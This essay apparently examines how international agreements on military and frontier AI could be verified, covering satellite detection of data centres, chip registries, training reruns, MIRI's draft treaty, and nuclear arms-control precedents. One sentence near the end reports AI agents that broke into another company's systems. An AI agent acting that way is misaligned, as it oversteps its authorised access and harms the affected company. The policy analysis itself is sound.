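Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse arms control because inspectors see too much. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival look. An agreement must therefore be transparent enough to expose cheating, yet reveal so little else that the inspected state stays safe, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

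In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches. A secret effort costs k in each period and succeeds with probability λ. Success is visible to everyone. If the effort fails, the watching state still notices it with probability τ. G is what the cheater gains from the new weapons, compared with what it would get if caught. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which the watching state can use to reward compliance. With δ as the weight on the next period, the first state complies if

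**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k**

The left side is what the state expects to lose by being found out, and the right side is what it expects to gain by cheating. With the invented values δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.05, G = 5 and S = 1, the watching state must notice a failed effort at least 38% of the time. Suppose its inspectors also learn things that would reduce their own side's losses in a war. Avoiding war then saves less, so S falls. If S falls to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the required chance of detection rises to 88%. If S falls below about 0.44, even certain detection is not enough to deter cheating. More intrusive inspection raises τ, but it can also lower S enough to make the agreement fail.

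Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three rivalries that account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. After 1991, they argue, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, even though it had no weapons programme left to hide. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits on arms without inspectors. The powers did agree to limit large warships, which Coe and Vaynman say spies could reliably count. That seems to overstate how reliable the spies were, since the United States missed most of Japan's violations. During the Cold War, most superpower agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

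### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, extended this argument to 24 military technologies. They asked how easily an observer can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors must look. They also asked how widely armed forces and the economy use it, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors will see.

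| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with restricted inspections, or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last cell a "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it, with good reason. Military and civilian developers use the same chips and training methods, and a finished model can be put to a different use without any visible change to the building that houses it. Mythos can find software weaknesses for a defender or an attacker. AI is also becoming part of banks, hospitals, weapons and intelligence work, and one data centre may serve several of them.

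Companies would object to inspectors as well. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), American drug companies lobbied against the verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets. AI companies have more to fear because a thief can copy an entire model.

The argument is strongest against limits on military AI alone. If a limit covered every large training run, inspectors would not have to tell military runs from civilian ones, though they would still see secrets. The test-ban treaty avoids the same difficulty by banning all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. But countries gave up little of value when they renounced peaceful nuclear explosions, whereas a cap on training would deprive them of civilian products they want.

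### Finding the data centres

Large AI data centres are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect those that draw more than about 10 megawatts. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts often use as a unit for comparing AI hardware. A data centre's most distinctive feature is its cooling equipment. Infrared cameras can pick up the waste heat, and power lines and substations are visible too.

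Smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings. A government could also hide a large one in a factory that would use a lot of electricity anyway. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter. Their draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. There has been little research on less obvious hiding places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether outsiders could detect computers on the seabed.

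Under a chip registry, officials would record each chip's serial number when it was made and track the chip through packaging, sale and installation. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible for new chips because so few companies make them, but millions of chips are already in use. Epoch AI, a research organization, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It located data centres holding 15% of the total, using public sources and looking only for large sites. Hundreds of thousands of chips, possibly millions, have no known owner.

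An honest registry would also omit smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s to China. Even 100,000 would fill ten data centres of the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect, or a hundred smaller ones that they would probably miss.

### Checking what the chips do

Satellites and registries show where the chips are but not what they compute. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe ways to check what chips compute without handing over models or data. They think several largely independent methods could eventually give rival states confidence that the others are complying, but many of the technologies had not been built or tested against determined cheats when they wrote.

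**Reports from the chip.** A chip could log its own work and sign the log with a secret key, so that an inspector could check the log remotely. Some necessary features are already common, such as a start-up check that the chip is running approved software. But a government that owns the chip can take it apart and try to forge the log. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that mechanisms that could withstand secret cheating by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since. Existing chips would need new firmware, which their owners could refuse to install. The Chinese government would also have to believe that a reporting system in an American-designed chip did not spy for the United States.

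**Devices attached to the chips.** Taps on network cables could record the data that chips exchange, and meters could measure the power they use. With current methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so the traffic helps show which of the two the chips are doing. Both countries could examine the devices before installing them, and could fit them to old chips. But Baker and colleagues list the design of suitable taps, sensors and tamper-proof enclosures among the unsolved problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also warns that one check becomes difficult if a data centre mixes older, less efficient chips with newer ones, or AI chips with other kinds.

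The simplest on-site check is to make sure that nobody secretly moves chips in or out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this is less than two years away, because existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them. There is a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors at the gates of designated missile plants weigh, and in some cases x-ray, large vehicles as they left. The inspectors could not enter the plants, which kept many secrets safe. At a data centre, however, this kind of check would confirm only that the chips were still inside.

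An inspector could check a developer's account of its training by rerunning parts of it. The developer would keep the code, the data and a series of saved versions of the model. The inspector would pick stretches of training at random, repeat them on a trusted computer and compare each result with the next saved version. If the developer had falsified 1% of the stretches, an inspector who reran 200 of them would have an 87% chance of picking at least one false stretch. But identical software can give slightly different results on different runs, and a dishonest developer might design data that passes the test. Reruns also can't detect training that the developer never declared.

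Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them the closest to ready. A large secret project needs researchers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. But the Soviet biological weapons programme also had a huge staff and stayed largely hidden for 14 years. Scher and colleagues would offer informants and their families asylum, which might help a Chinese engineer who can travel but does little for one whose government has taken her passport.

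### The MIRI draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues describes what a full inspection system might involve. It measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, and hardware in H100-equivalents.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training that uses less than 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Notice in advance, approval and monitoring |
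| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or one network | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in 2025, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 that year, which means few individuals would own enough chips to be affected.

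Inspection would work as follows:

1. Within 120 days, each country finds its clusters, moves them into declared facilities and registers the chips. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
2. Owners give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors may watch the transfer.
3. Inspectors have continuing access to the facilities, backed by cameras, meters and reruns. If they cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off.
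4. Before a medium-sized training run, the developer shows inspectors its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and they may not take storage devices away.
5. If a country suspects a hidden site, it can ask for a challenge inspection. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the order. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

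The fifth step has a serious flaw. An Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would be informative, and both countries would keep their intelligence services, but the draft would work least well for inspections of the United States or China, which it was mainly written for.

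Scher and colleagues would give inspectors less access to sensitive facilities and rely more on automated checks there, because intelligence agencies and armed forces may not want their data centres monitored at all. This makes the agreement easier to accept, but the facilities that matter most to a military race would get the least intrusive inspections.

The register also illustrates Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. To verify compliance, each government would give its main rival a list of its most valuable computers. Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated partly because concentrated chips are easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. A Chinese military planner would see the register as a list of targets, and would remember that Iran declared a new enrichment plant the day before Israel attacked.

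### One data centre for one month

Consider a data centre with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites reliably detect. The draft's calculations assume that each chip uses 8-bit arithmetic and achieves half of its theoretical speed, which comes to about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The whole data centre therefore performs about 10¹⁹ per second, or 2.6 × 10²⁵ in 30 days. That is 26 times the draft's limit for a single training run. Smaller clusters take longer to reach it:

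| H100s | FLOP in 30 days | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 12 days |
| 100 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 117 days |
| 16 | 4.1 × 10²² | 2 years |

Suppose the operator declares that it spent the month answering customers' questions with an existing model. An inspector can count the chips and read the electricity meter. At 700 watts each, the chips would use about 5 gigawatt-hours in a month at full power. Comparing the meter reading with that figure would show whether the chips had been idle or busy, but heavy use would be consistent with both the declared work and a banned training run.

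The inspector then compares the operator's records with the computation the chips could have done. If records and reruns account for 95% of the month's capacity, the missing 5% is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for a banned run. The inspector must account for more than 96% to rule out a banned run, and more than 99.96% to rule out an undeclared run of 10²² FLOP. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty at large plutonium plants.

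An honest operator could easily have a 5% gap, because chips break down, wait for data and work at varying efficiency. Baker and colleagues list estimating that efficiency among the open problems. The draft would therefore also let inspectors limit the speed of the connections between chips. With slow enough connections, the chips can still run a finished model but cannot practically train a large one, so the inspector need not account for every operation.

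A higher limit would be far easier to check. If the agreement banned only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the same data centre would need 117 days at full capacity to break it, and a 5% gap would take more than six years to add up to a violation. Governments that chose a higher limit would need fewer inspectors and reveal fewer secrets, but would also permit more powerful models.

An operator whose data centre can complete a banned run in 28 hours could finish it before inspectors arrived, then copy the model to another site. Inspectors who visited only occasionally would discover the breach too late, if at all, so even an agency with no power beyond reporting would need people or instruments on site around the clock.

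### Software that changes after the inspector leaves

Many military systems do not need a large training run. Training a model to recognize vehicles from a drone might take about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly as much as well-known image classifiers from the 2010s. Sixteen H100s, which the draft leaves unmonitored, could do that in about ten minutes. A developer could also adapt a model someone else has published.

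Inspecting the weapon would not help much. An inspector could confirm which version of the software a drone was running, but the operator could install another the next day. A radio link to a human controller shows that a person could approve each strike, but not that anyone will. To verify either, the inspector would have to monitor the drone in service, which would reveal its location and probably how to defeat it. Hardly any army would accept that. The understanding on human involvement that Bessent announced after the Shenzhen meeting is hard to verify for the same reason.

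Mythos and similar models fall between the two cases. Training a successor would probably leave physical traces, but an intelligence agency can look for weaknesses in foreign networks just by running the existing model. The MIRI draft would allow this, since it permits continued use of existing models. Scher and colleagues admit that it is much harder to check whether a running model is doing something dangerous than whether somebody is training a new one.

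Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, governments should regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for how their warships and aircraft behaved near each other at sea, without limiting the size of either fleet. A similar rule might require autonomous drones to keep a certain distance from the other side's ships. Each side could see a breach without inspecting any software, but only after a drone had come too close.

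### Does greater efficiency make compute limits useless?

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips a month to train today would take about 1,100 chips in two years and 120 in four. Satellites could probably find the 10,000-chip cluster but not the two smaller ones. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the computation needed by a factor of seven.

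The MIRI draft would ban or control research that makes general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on training methods designed to escape monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to interview and keep track of. But they acknowledge that a small group with ordinary computers can develop an improved algorithm. A state could hide such a group much more easily than a data centre.

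Koopmanschap and Barten reply more narrowly that chips tracked from the factory stay tracked however little computation a dangerous model needs, and that an operator can always switch off a monitored facility. The search for hidden chips fails first. Hidden chips become obsolete within a few years, but efficiency may improve faster than they disappear. If half of them stopped working over two years and efficiency rose ninefold in the same period, the remaining half could train 4.5 times as much as the full stock could at the start.

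The objection is also weaker against an agreement meant to slow an arms race than against one meant to prevent superintelligence. MIRI considers a model above some level of capability dangerous whoever builds it, so a small hidden cluster that reaches that level would defeat the agreement's purpose. Military rivals care more about who is ahead, and the improvements that make small clusters more powerful do the same for large data centres. A state confined to hidden clusters would therefore probably stay behind one that fully used its declared facilities. But if both sides had agreed to keep those facilities idle, even a small hidden cluster could put a cheater ahead.

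### What inspectors could do by consent

The methods differ in whose cooperation they need:

| Method | Who must cooperate | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and national intelligence | Nobody in the inspected state | In use |
| Chip registry | Manufacturers, sellers and owners | Sales records exist, but an international registry is only a proposal |
| Whistleblower programmes | Individual employees | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
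| Gate checks and shared cameras | The host government and the operator | Possible with existing equipment |
| Reruns of training | The developer | Partly worked out on paper |
| Network taps and sensors | The operator | Still need development and testing |
| Reports from the chip | The designer and the owner | Some features exist, but not a version secure against states |

None of the methods strictly requires a treaty, since states can admit inspectors under a political commitment, as they did under the Stockholm Document. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes trial inspections of data centres as a step towards an international agency. Trials would also be a cheap way to find out how large the gaps in operators' records are, which desk research cannot establish.

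Inspection by consent is much less useful for proving that a rival has hidden nothing. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary chip registration for this reason. They argue that some owners would refuse and that, even if both governments took part, each would assume the other was holding chips back. A state that volunteers for inspection also chooses which sites to show and can stop when it has something to hide, as Russia did when it turned down inspections before invading Ukraine.

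How much monitoring rivals accept may depend on what they expect of each other. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political change at home can open the way to arms control. States that had relied on informal understandings then tend to choose light monitoring, while those that had expected deception take a risk on intensive verification. The United States and China seem much closer to the second group, which is a problem for an agency that could offer only light monitoring.

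Such an agency would do best to start with the largest data centres. Satellites already show where these are, so a government would reveal little by letting inspectors count the chips entering and leaving. The count could correct a rival's exaggerated estimate of how many chips there were, though it would not show what they were computing.

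## Starting with nonbinding rules and making them binding later

Supporters of a nonbinding AI agency can accept most of the objections so far and reply that the agency is only a first step. Erdélyi and Goldsmith argued this in 2018, hoping that nonbinding rules would become binding over time. Governments took the opposite approach with nuclear technology, starting with a plan for an extremely strong agency and settling for a modest one eleven years later.

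### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 advisers to the US State Department, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspectors could not stop a country from misusing dangerous nuclear plants it owned. They proposed that an international authority own the plants instead. This would make inspection easier, because any country that ran such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever purpose it claimed.

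Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen largely to please Congress, presented a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of his speech published by Atomic Archive, also gives the authority power to license and inspect less dangerous work, and the sole right to study nuclear explosives. Baruch estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants could build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He thought this left too little time for long debate, so he wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Oppenheimer's group had relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

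The Soviet Union objected to the timetable as well as to losing its veto. The authority would start by surveying the world's uranium, including Soviet deposits, while the United States would give up its bombs last. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the Americans could have obtained the survey results and then abandoned the plan. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that Moscow had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to show both at once. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who had been the French delegation's scientific adviser, writes in *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986) that Soviet leaders also relied on secrecy about the location of their factories as protection against atomic attack.

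Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months of ratification, and police themselves. On 30 December the commission adopted the American plan by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked it.

A fairer timetable probably wouldn't have saved the plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor started up within a week of the vote. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko saying forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman wouldn't either. American support was also thin. Many officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, and Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime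 bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that any of several causes might have been enough. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports one researcher, Boudreaux, as drawing the lesson for AI that rivals won't regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

### The weaker offer of 1947

In June 1947 Gromyko proposed a system closer to today's nuclear regime. Countries would keep their own plants, and an international commission would inspect mines and factories periodically, investigate suspected violations and make recommendations to the Security Council. Goldschmidt wrote home that the odds of a general agreement had improved from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty.

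Goldschmidt then helped to draft the statement in which the majority rejected the Soviet scheme in April 1948, on the grounds that it could not prevent diversion, had no effective means of detecting secret work and did not provide for prompt enforcement. Looking back in 1986, he called the decision a case of "the better being the enemy of the good". The same objections would have ruled out the NPT, which 127 countries without nuclear weapons had joined by then.

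Goldschmidt thinks that if talks had been well advanced when the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949, they might have led to a treaty that left two nuclear powers with a few bombs each. The United States had only about two dozen in mid-1948. But the Soviet offer required the United States to disarm before inspections were agreed, and Goldschmidt concedes that Moscow may have made the offer because it was sure of a refusal. Stalin's papers support that suspicion. His foreign minister, Molotov, suggested adding inspection to the Soviet position in November 1946, after the Americans had attacked the Soviets for leaving it out.

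The majority therefore gave up a small chance of a very large gain. In 1957, by contrast, governments lost little by accepting a modest IAEA, because Britain also had the bomb by then and neither superpower was offering to give up its arsenal.

### The Irish resolution and the Nonproliferation Treaty

Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, brought the spread of nuclear weapons before the General Assembly year after year. O'Driscoll (2024), in *The Aiken factor*, credits his tenacity for the resolutions of 1959, 1960 and 1961. The 1960 resolution asked for voluntary measures until governments reached a permanent agreement, and passed by 68 votes to 0 with 26 abstentions, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament*. The 1961 resolution called for a treaty under which nuclear states would not hand over weapons or the knowledge to make them, and other states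 would not make or acquire them. The Assembly adopted that resolution unanimously on 4 December 1961. Ireland had avoided a recorded vote, which got around French objections, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

Little happened for the next three years. Washington was considering a NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several countries, which would have given West Germany a share in running it. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025) calls this plan a serious stumbling block.

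China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, gave both superpowers a stronger reason to settle. American intelligence was warning that as many as 15 countries had incentives to build a bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). The United States feared that nuclear-armed allies could drag it into a war, and the Soviet Union realized that it might soon border several nuclear states, according to VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Two* (2020). Negotiations began in 1965. By the end of 1966 the United States had dropped the fleet, and the Soviet Union had in effect accepted American bombs in Europe as long as Americans controlled them. The two countries presented identical drafts in August 1967, and the treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968.

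The two promises in the Irish resolution became the treaty's first two articles, so Aiken had supplied a usable outline, though not the motive for a treaty. Lawrence Weiler, an American official who worked on the treaty, told the Arms Control Association (*Lawrence Weiler*) that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on long-range weapons until Germany's nuclear future was settled. The superpowers could probably have written those two articles without Ireland, though perhaps not as soon.

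### Outer space, the IAEA and Chernobyl

The rules for outer space became binding faster. In October 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the General Assembly called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The United States supported the resolution without inspections because it thought its tracking stations could detect weapons in orbit. In December the Assembly adopted a declaration of principles, including that no country could claim the Moon. By 1966 both superpowers had landed probes on the Moon, and each had reason to stop the other from claiming territory there. They negotiated the Outer Space Treaty in about six months and signed it in January 1967.

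They gave up little by signing the treaty, since missiles based on land or in submarines were cheaper and more accurate than bombs in orbit. The Soviet Union also kept testing a missile that sent its warhead through part of an orbit, which American officials conceded did not break the treaty.

The IAEA is a less exact precedent because it began with a binding statute. The statute provided for inspections, but member states were slow to use that power. In the agency's first years, the Soviet Union sided with India and other developing countries against strict safeguards. The agency's first inspection rules, from 1961, covered only small reactors. The Soviet Union became more cooperative around 1963, and the agency soon extended its rules to large reactors and fuel plants. The NPT then gave the agency a much bigger job, and in 1971 its Board approved a model agreement for inspecting all of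 a country's nuclear material. Wider access to undeclared sites followed in 1997, after the discoveries in Iraq.

Nonbinding rules became binding fastest after Chernobyl. In January 1985 the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on which nuclear accidents states should report and what information they should share. Few governments took much notice of them until the reactor exploded in April 1986. Negotiators then had a text to work from, which is one reason they could finish the binding convention on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents by September.

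### Rules that never became binding

In December 1993 the General Assembly called for a treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The Conference on Disarmament agreed on a negotiating mandate in 1995. But its members decide by consensus, and they spent years arguing over which other subjects to discuss alongside the treaty. They agreed on a programme of work in 2009, but Pakistan then blocked it, fearing that a production ban would lock in India's larger potential stockpile. The conference has not completed a treaty since its test ban talks in 1996.

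Missile rules have stayed voluntary too. The Missile Technology Control Regime is still an informal arrangement after 39 years. More than 140 states have joined the Hague Code of Conduct, which asks them to announce launches in advance, but China has not. The countries with the most missiles have shown little interest in limiting them by global treaty. Satellite rockets also use much the same technology as long-range missiles.

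| First step | Binding result | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA opens, July 1957 | Model agreement for full inspections, 1971 | About 14 years |
| Irish resolution, December 1961 | NPT, signed July 1968 | 6 years 7 months |
| Space declaration, December 1963 | Outer Space Treaty, signed January 1967 | 3 years 1 month |
| IAEA accident guidelines, January 1985 | Notification convention, September 1986 | 1 year 8 months |
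| Resolution on material for weapons, December 1993 | None | Nearly 33 years so far |
| Hague Code of Conduct, November 2002 | None | 24 years so far |

### Why some rules hardened

Washington and Moscow agreed on the main terms of both 1960s treaties, and no other country could block them. American and Soviet co-chairmen ran the committee that negotiated the NPT, France did not take its seat, and the General Assembly endorsed the result by majority vote. The two powers also supported talks on fissile material for weapons, but the Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, which gave Pakistan a veto. If the United States and China ever agree on a rule for military AI, they would do well to negotiate it outside any forum that requires consensus.

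Shocks sometimes help push governments towards rules, as China's test and Chernobyl did, but Sputnik sped up the space race. Two months after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the US and China agreed on an incident channel, but the attack hasn't led to a binding rule.

A clear definition of what states must do or avoid matters most once a shock has made governments willing to act. The Irish resolution specified what nuclear and non-nuclear states must not do, and the 1985 guidelines specified what to report. AI has no comparable definition. Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that governments can describe nuclear dangers much more concretely than the long-term risks of AI, about which experts still disagree.

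Only five countries had tested a nuclear weapon when the NPT opened for signature. Advanced AI is also concentrated, mostly in American and Chinese companies, so the number of parties that have it is less of an obstacle today than critics suggest. Zaidi and Dafoe see a deeper difference in how much a country gains from having more of the technology. Once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little to its security. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful, so a government has less reason to decide it has enough.

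The great powers also gave up very little in these successful cases. They promised not to give nuclear weapons to others or put them in orbit, and to report accidents that neighbours would detect anyway. The IAEA has had 69 years to build a reputation, but its inspectors still have no general right to check the five recognized nuclear powers' arsenals. This weakens Nabil's suggestion that the UN should begin with voluntary, nonmilitary work and use the experience and reputation it gains on harder subjects later. The UN is more likely to get agreement that way, but its civilian rules could become binding without ever applying to armed forces.

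### Can a weak body take the place of a stronger one?

Critics fear that governments will use a weak agency to look busy and avoid doing more. The best historical evidence for this is a treaty, the partial nuclear test ban of 1963. Early that year, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, and the superpowers disagreed by only a few on-site inspections per year. They settled for a ban that left out underground tests. Public pressure faded as radioactive fallout declined, and each superpower then carried out more tests underground than it had in all the years before. Negotiators took another 33 years to produce a complete ban.

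A disappointing result can also provoke stronger action. In May 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada and other dissatisfied states completed a ban on antipersonnel mines outside the convention the following year, although the United States, Russia and China didn't join. And in 1948 Goldschmidt and his colleagues were too attached to the ambitious plan for international ownership to explore the more modest option of inspections.

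Nonbinding AI measures can have displaced a stronger plan only if governments would otherwise have adopted one. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that there is no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the IAEA, and notes that the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, doesn't even mention an agency. Since governments didn't want an agency, the UN's scientific panel is very unlikely to have displaced one. In 2023, American officials offered voluntary measures as an alternative to a treaty on military AI, but the majority in favor of negotiations on autonomous weapons has held since. The Geneva talks are more likely to delay stronger action, because while they continue, opponents can tell the General Assembly that another forum is already dealing with the subject.

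### Years of diplomacy against months of AI progress

MIRI's researchers object to gradual steps mainly because they worry about acting too late. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, is another version of their proposed agreement. In a footnote, it advises against smaller first steps, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late.

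Scher and colleagues' own figures show how slow the historical sequences would be for AI. Suppose governments adopted their proposed training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a nonbinding text, then took as long to make it binding as they did with the Irish resolution. If training efficiency kept improving threefold a year, developers could by then train a model as capable as one trained at the limit today with about 1,400 times less computation. That is 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, too little to be monitored under the MIRI draft. At the speed of the space negotiations, developers would need about 30 times less computation, and at the speed of the accident guidelines, between six and seven times less.

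Guterres suggested an AI agency in July 2023. Slightly more time has passed since then than the space declaration took to become a treaty. Governments have used that time to create a panel and a dialogue that are not allowed to discuss military uses, while commercial AI has gone from chatbots to Mythos and to agents that broke into another company's systems.

These comparisons count against relying on nonbinding rules to become binding gradually, but also against doing nothing until there is a treaty. The Baruch Plan's supporters also thought they had little time, and insisting on a complete solution didn't produce one any sooner.

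### Features that might help a weak agency harden

A permanent technical staff could write rules before anyone needed them, as the IAEA did with its accident guidelines. The draft on If Anyone Builds It points out that the NPT could assign work to an existing agency, whereas an AI treaty would have to create one. Baruch wanted his proposed authority to lead the world in nuclear research because he thought it could not otherwise recognize misuse. A UN secretariat could hardly lead in AI, since private companies do most of the work and pay far better. Without access to the companies' newest models, its staff would soon be out of date. Governments can also keep an agency in place while restricting its budget, as they have done with the test-ban organization.

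Scheduled reviews force governments to return to a subject they might prefer to drop. Baruch's plan called for constantly re-examining the line between dangerous and harmless activities, which would suit AI even better than atomic energy. But three NPT review conferences in a row have failed, each with another public quarrel. Reviews have more effect if something expires unless governments act, but the deadline gives leverage to whichever side minds less if the arrangement ends. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 the nuclear powers badly wanted to extend it indefinitely. Other members agreed in return for a commitment to finish negotiating the test ban by 1996. In Geneva in 2026, by contrast, the expiring mandate helped Russia.

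Thresholds can oblige states to meet without first arguing about whether a meeting is justified. The Finnish-Norwegian call suggests something similar. But technical change can make a threshold useless, so someone needs the power to revise it quickly. The draft on the website lets the agency's director-general change compute limits immediately, but the changes lapse after 30 days unless a majority of the council approves them. States are unlikely to give an official that power over binding limits, but they might accept it if crossing a limit only triggered a meeting. Governments may also try to stay just below a threshold, as Russia did with its troop numbers, or refuse to attend the meeting, as Russia did in February 2022.

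National laws could make an agency's standards binding without a treaty, as they already do in many countries with the IAEA's safety standards. If American and Chinese law both required AI companies to report serious incidents, a later treaty would mostly confirm what both countries were already doing, and the Senate would have less reason to reject it. But legislatures tend to exempt armed forces, as the European Union did in its AI Act. A country that acts first also restricts its own companies but not its rival's. It could avoid this by passing a law that takes effect only when the rival passes an equivalent one, but the test-ban treaty has a similar condition and is still not in force after 30 years.
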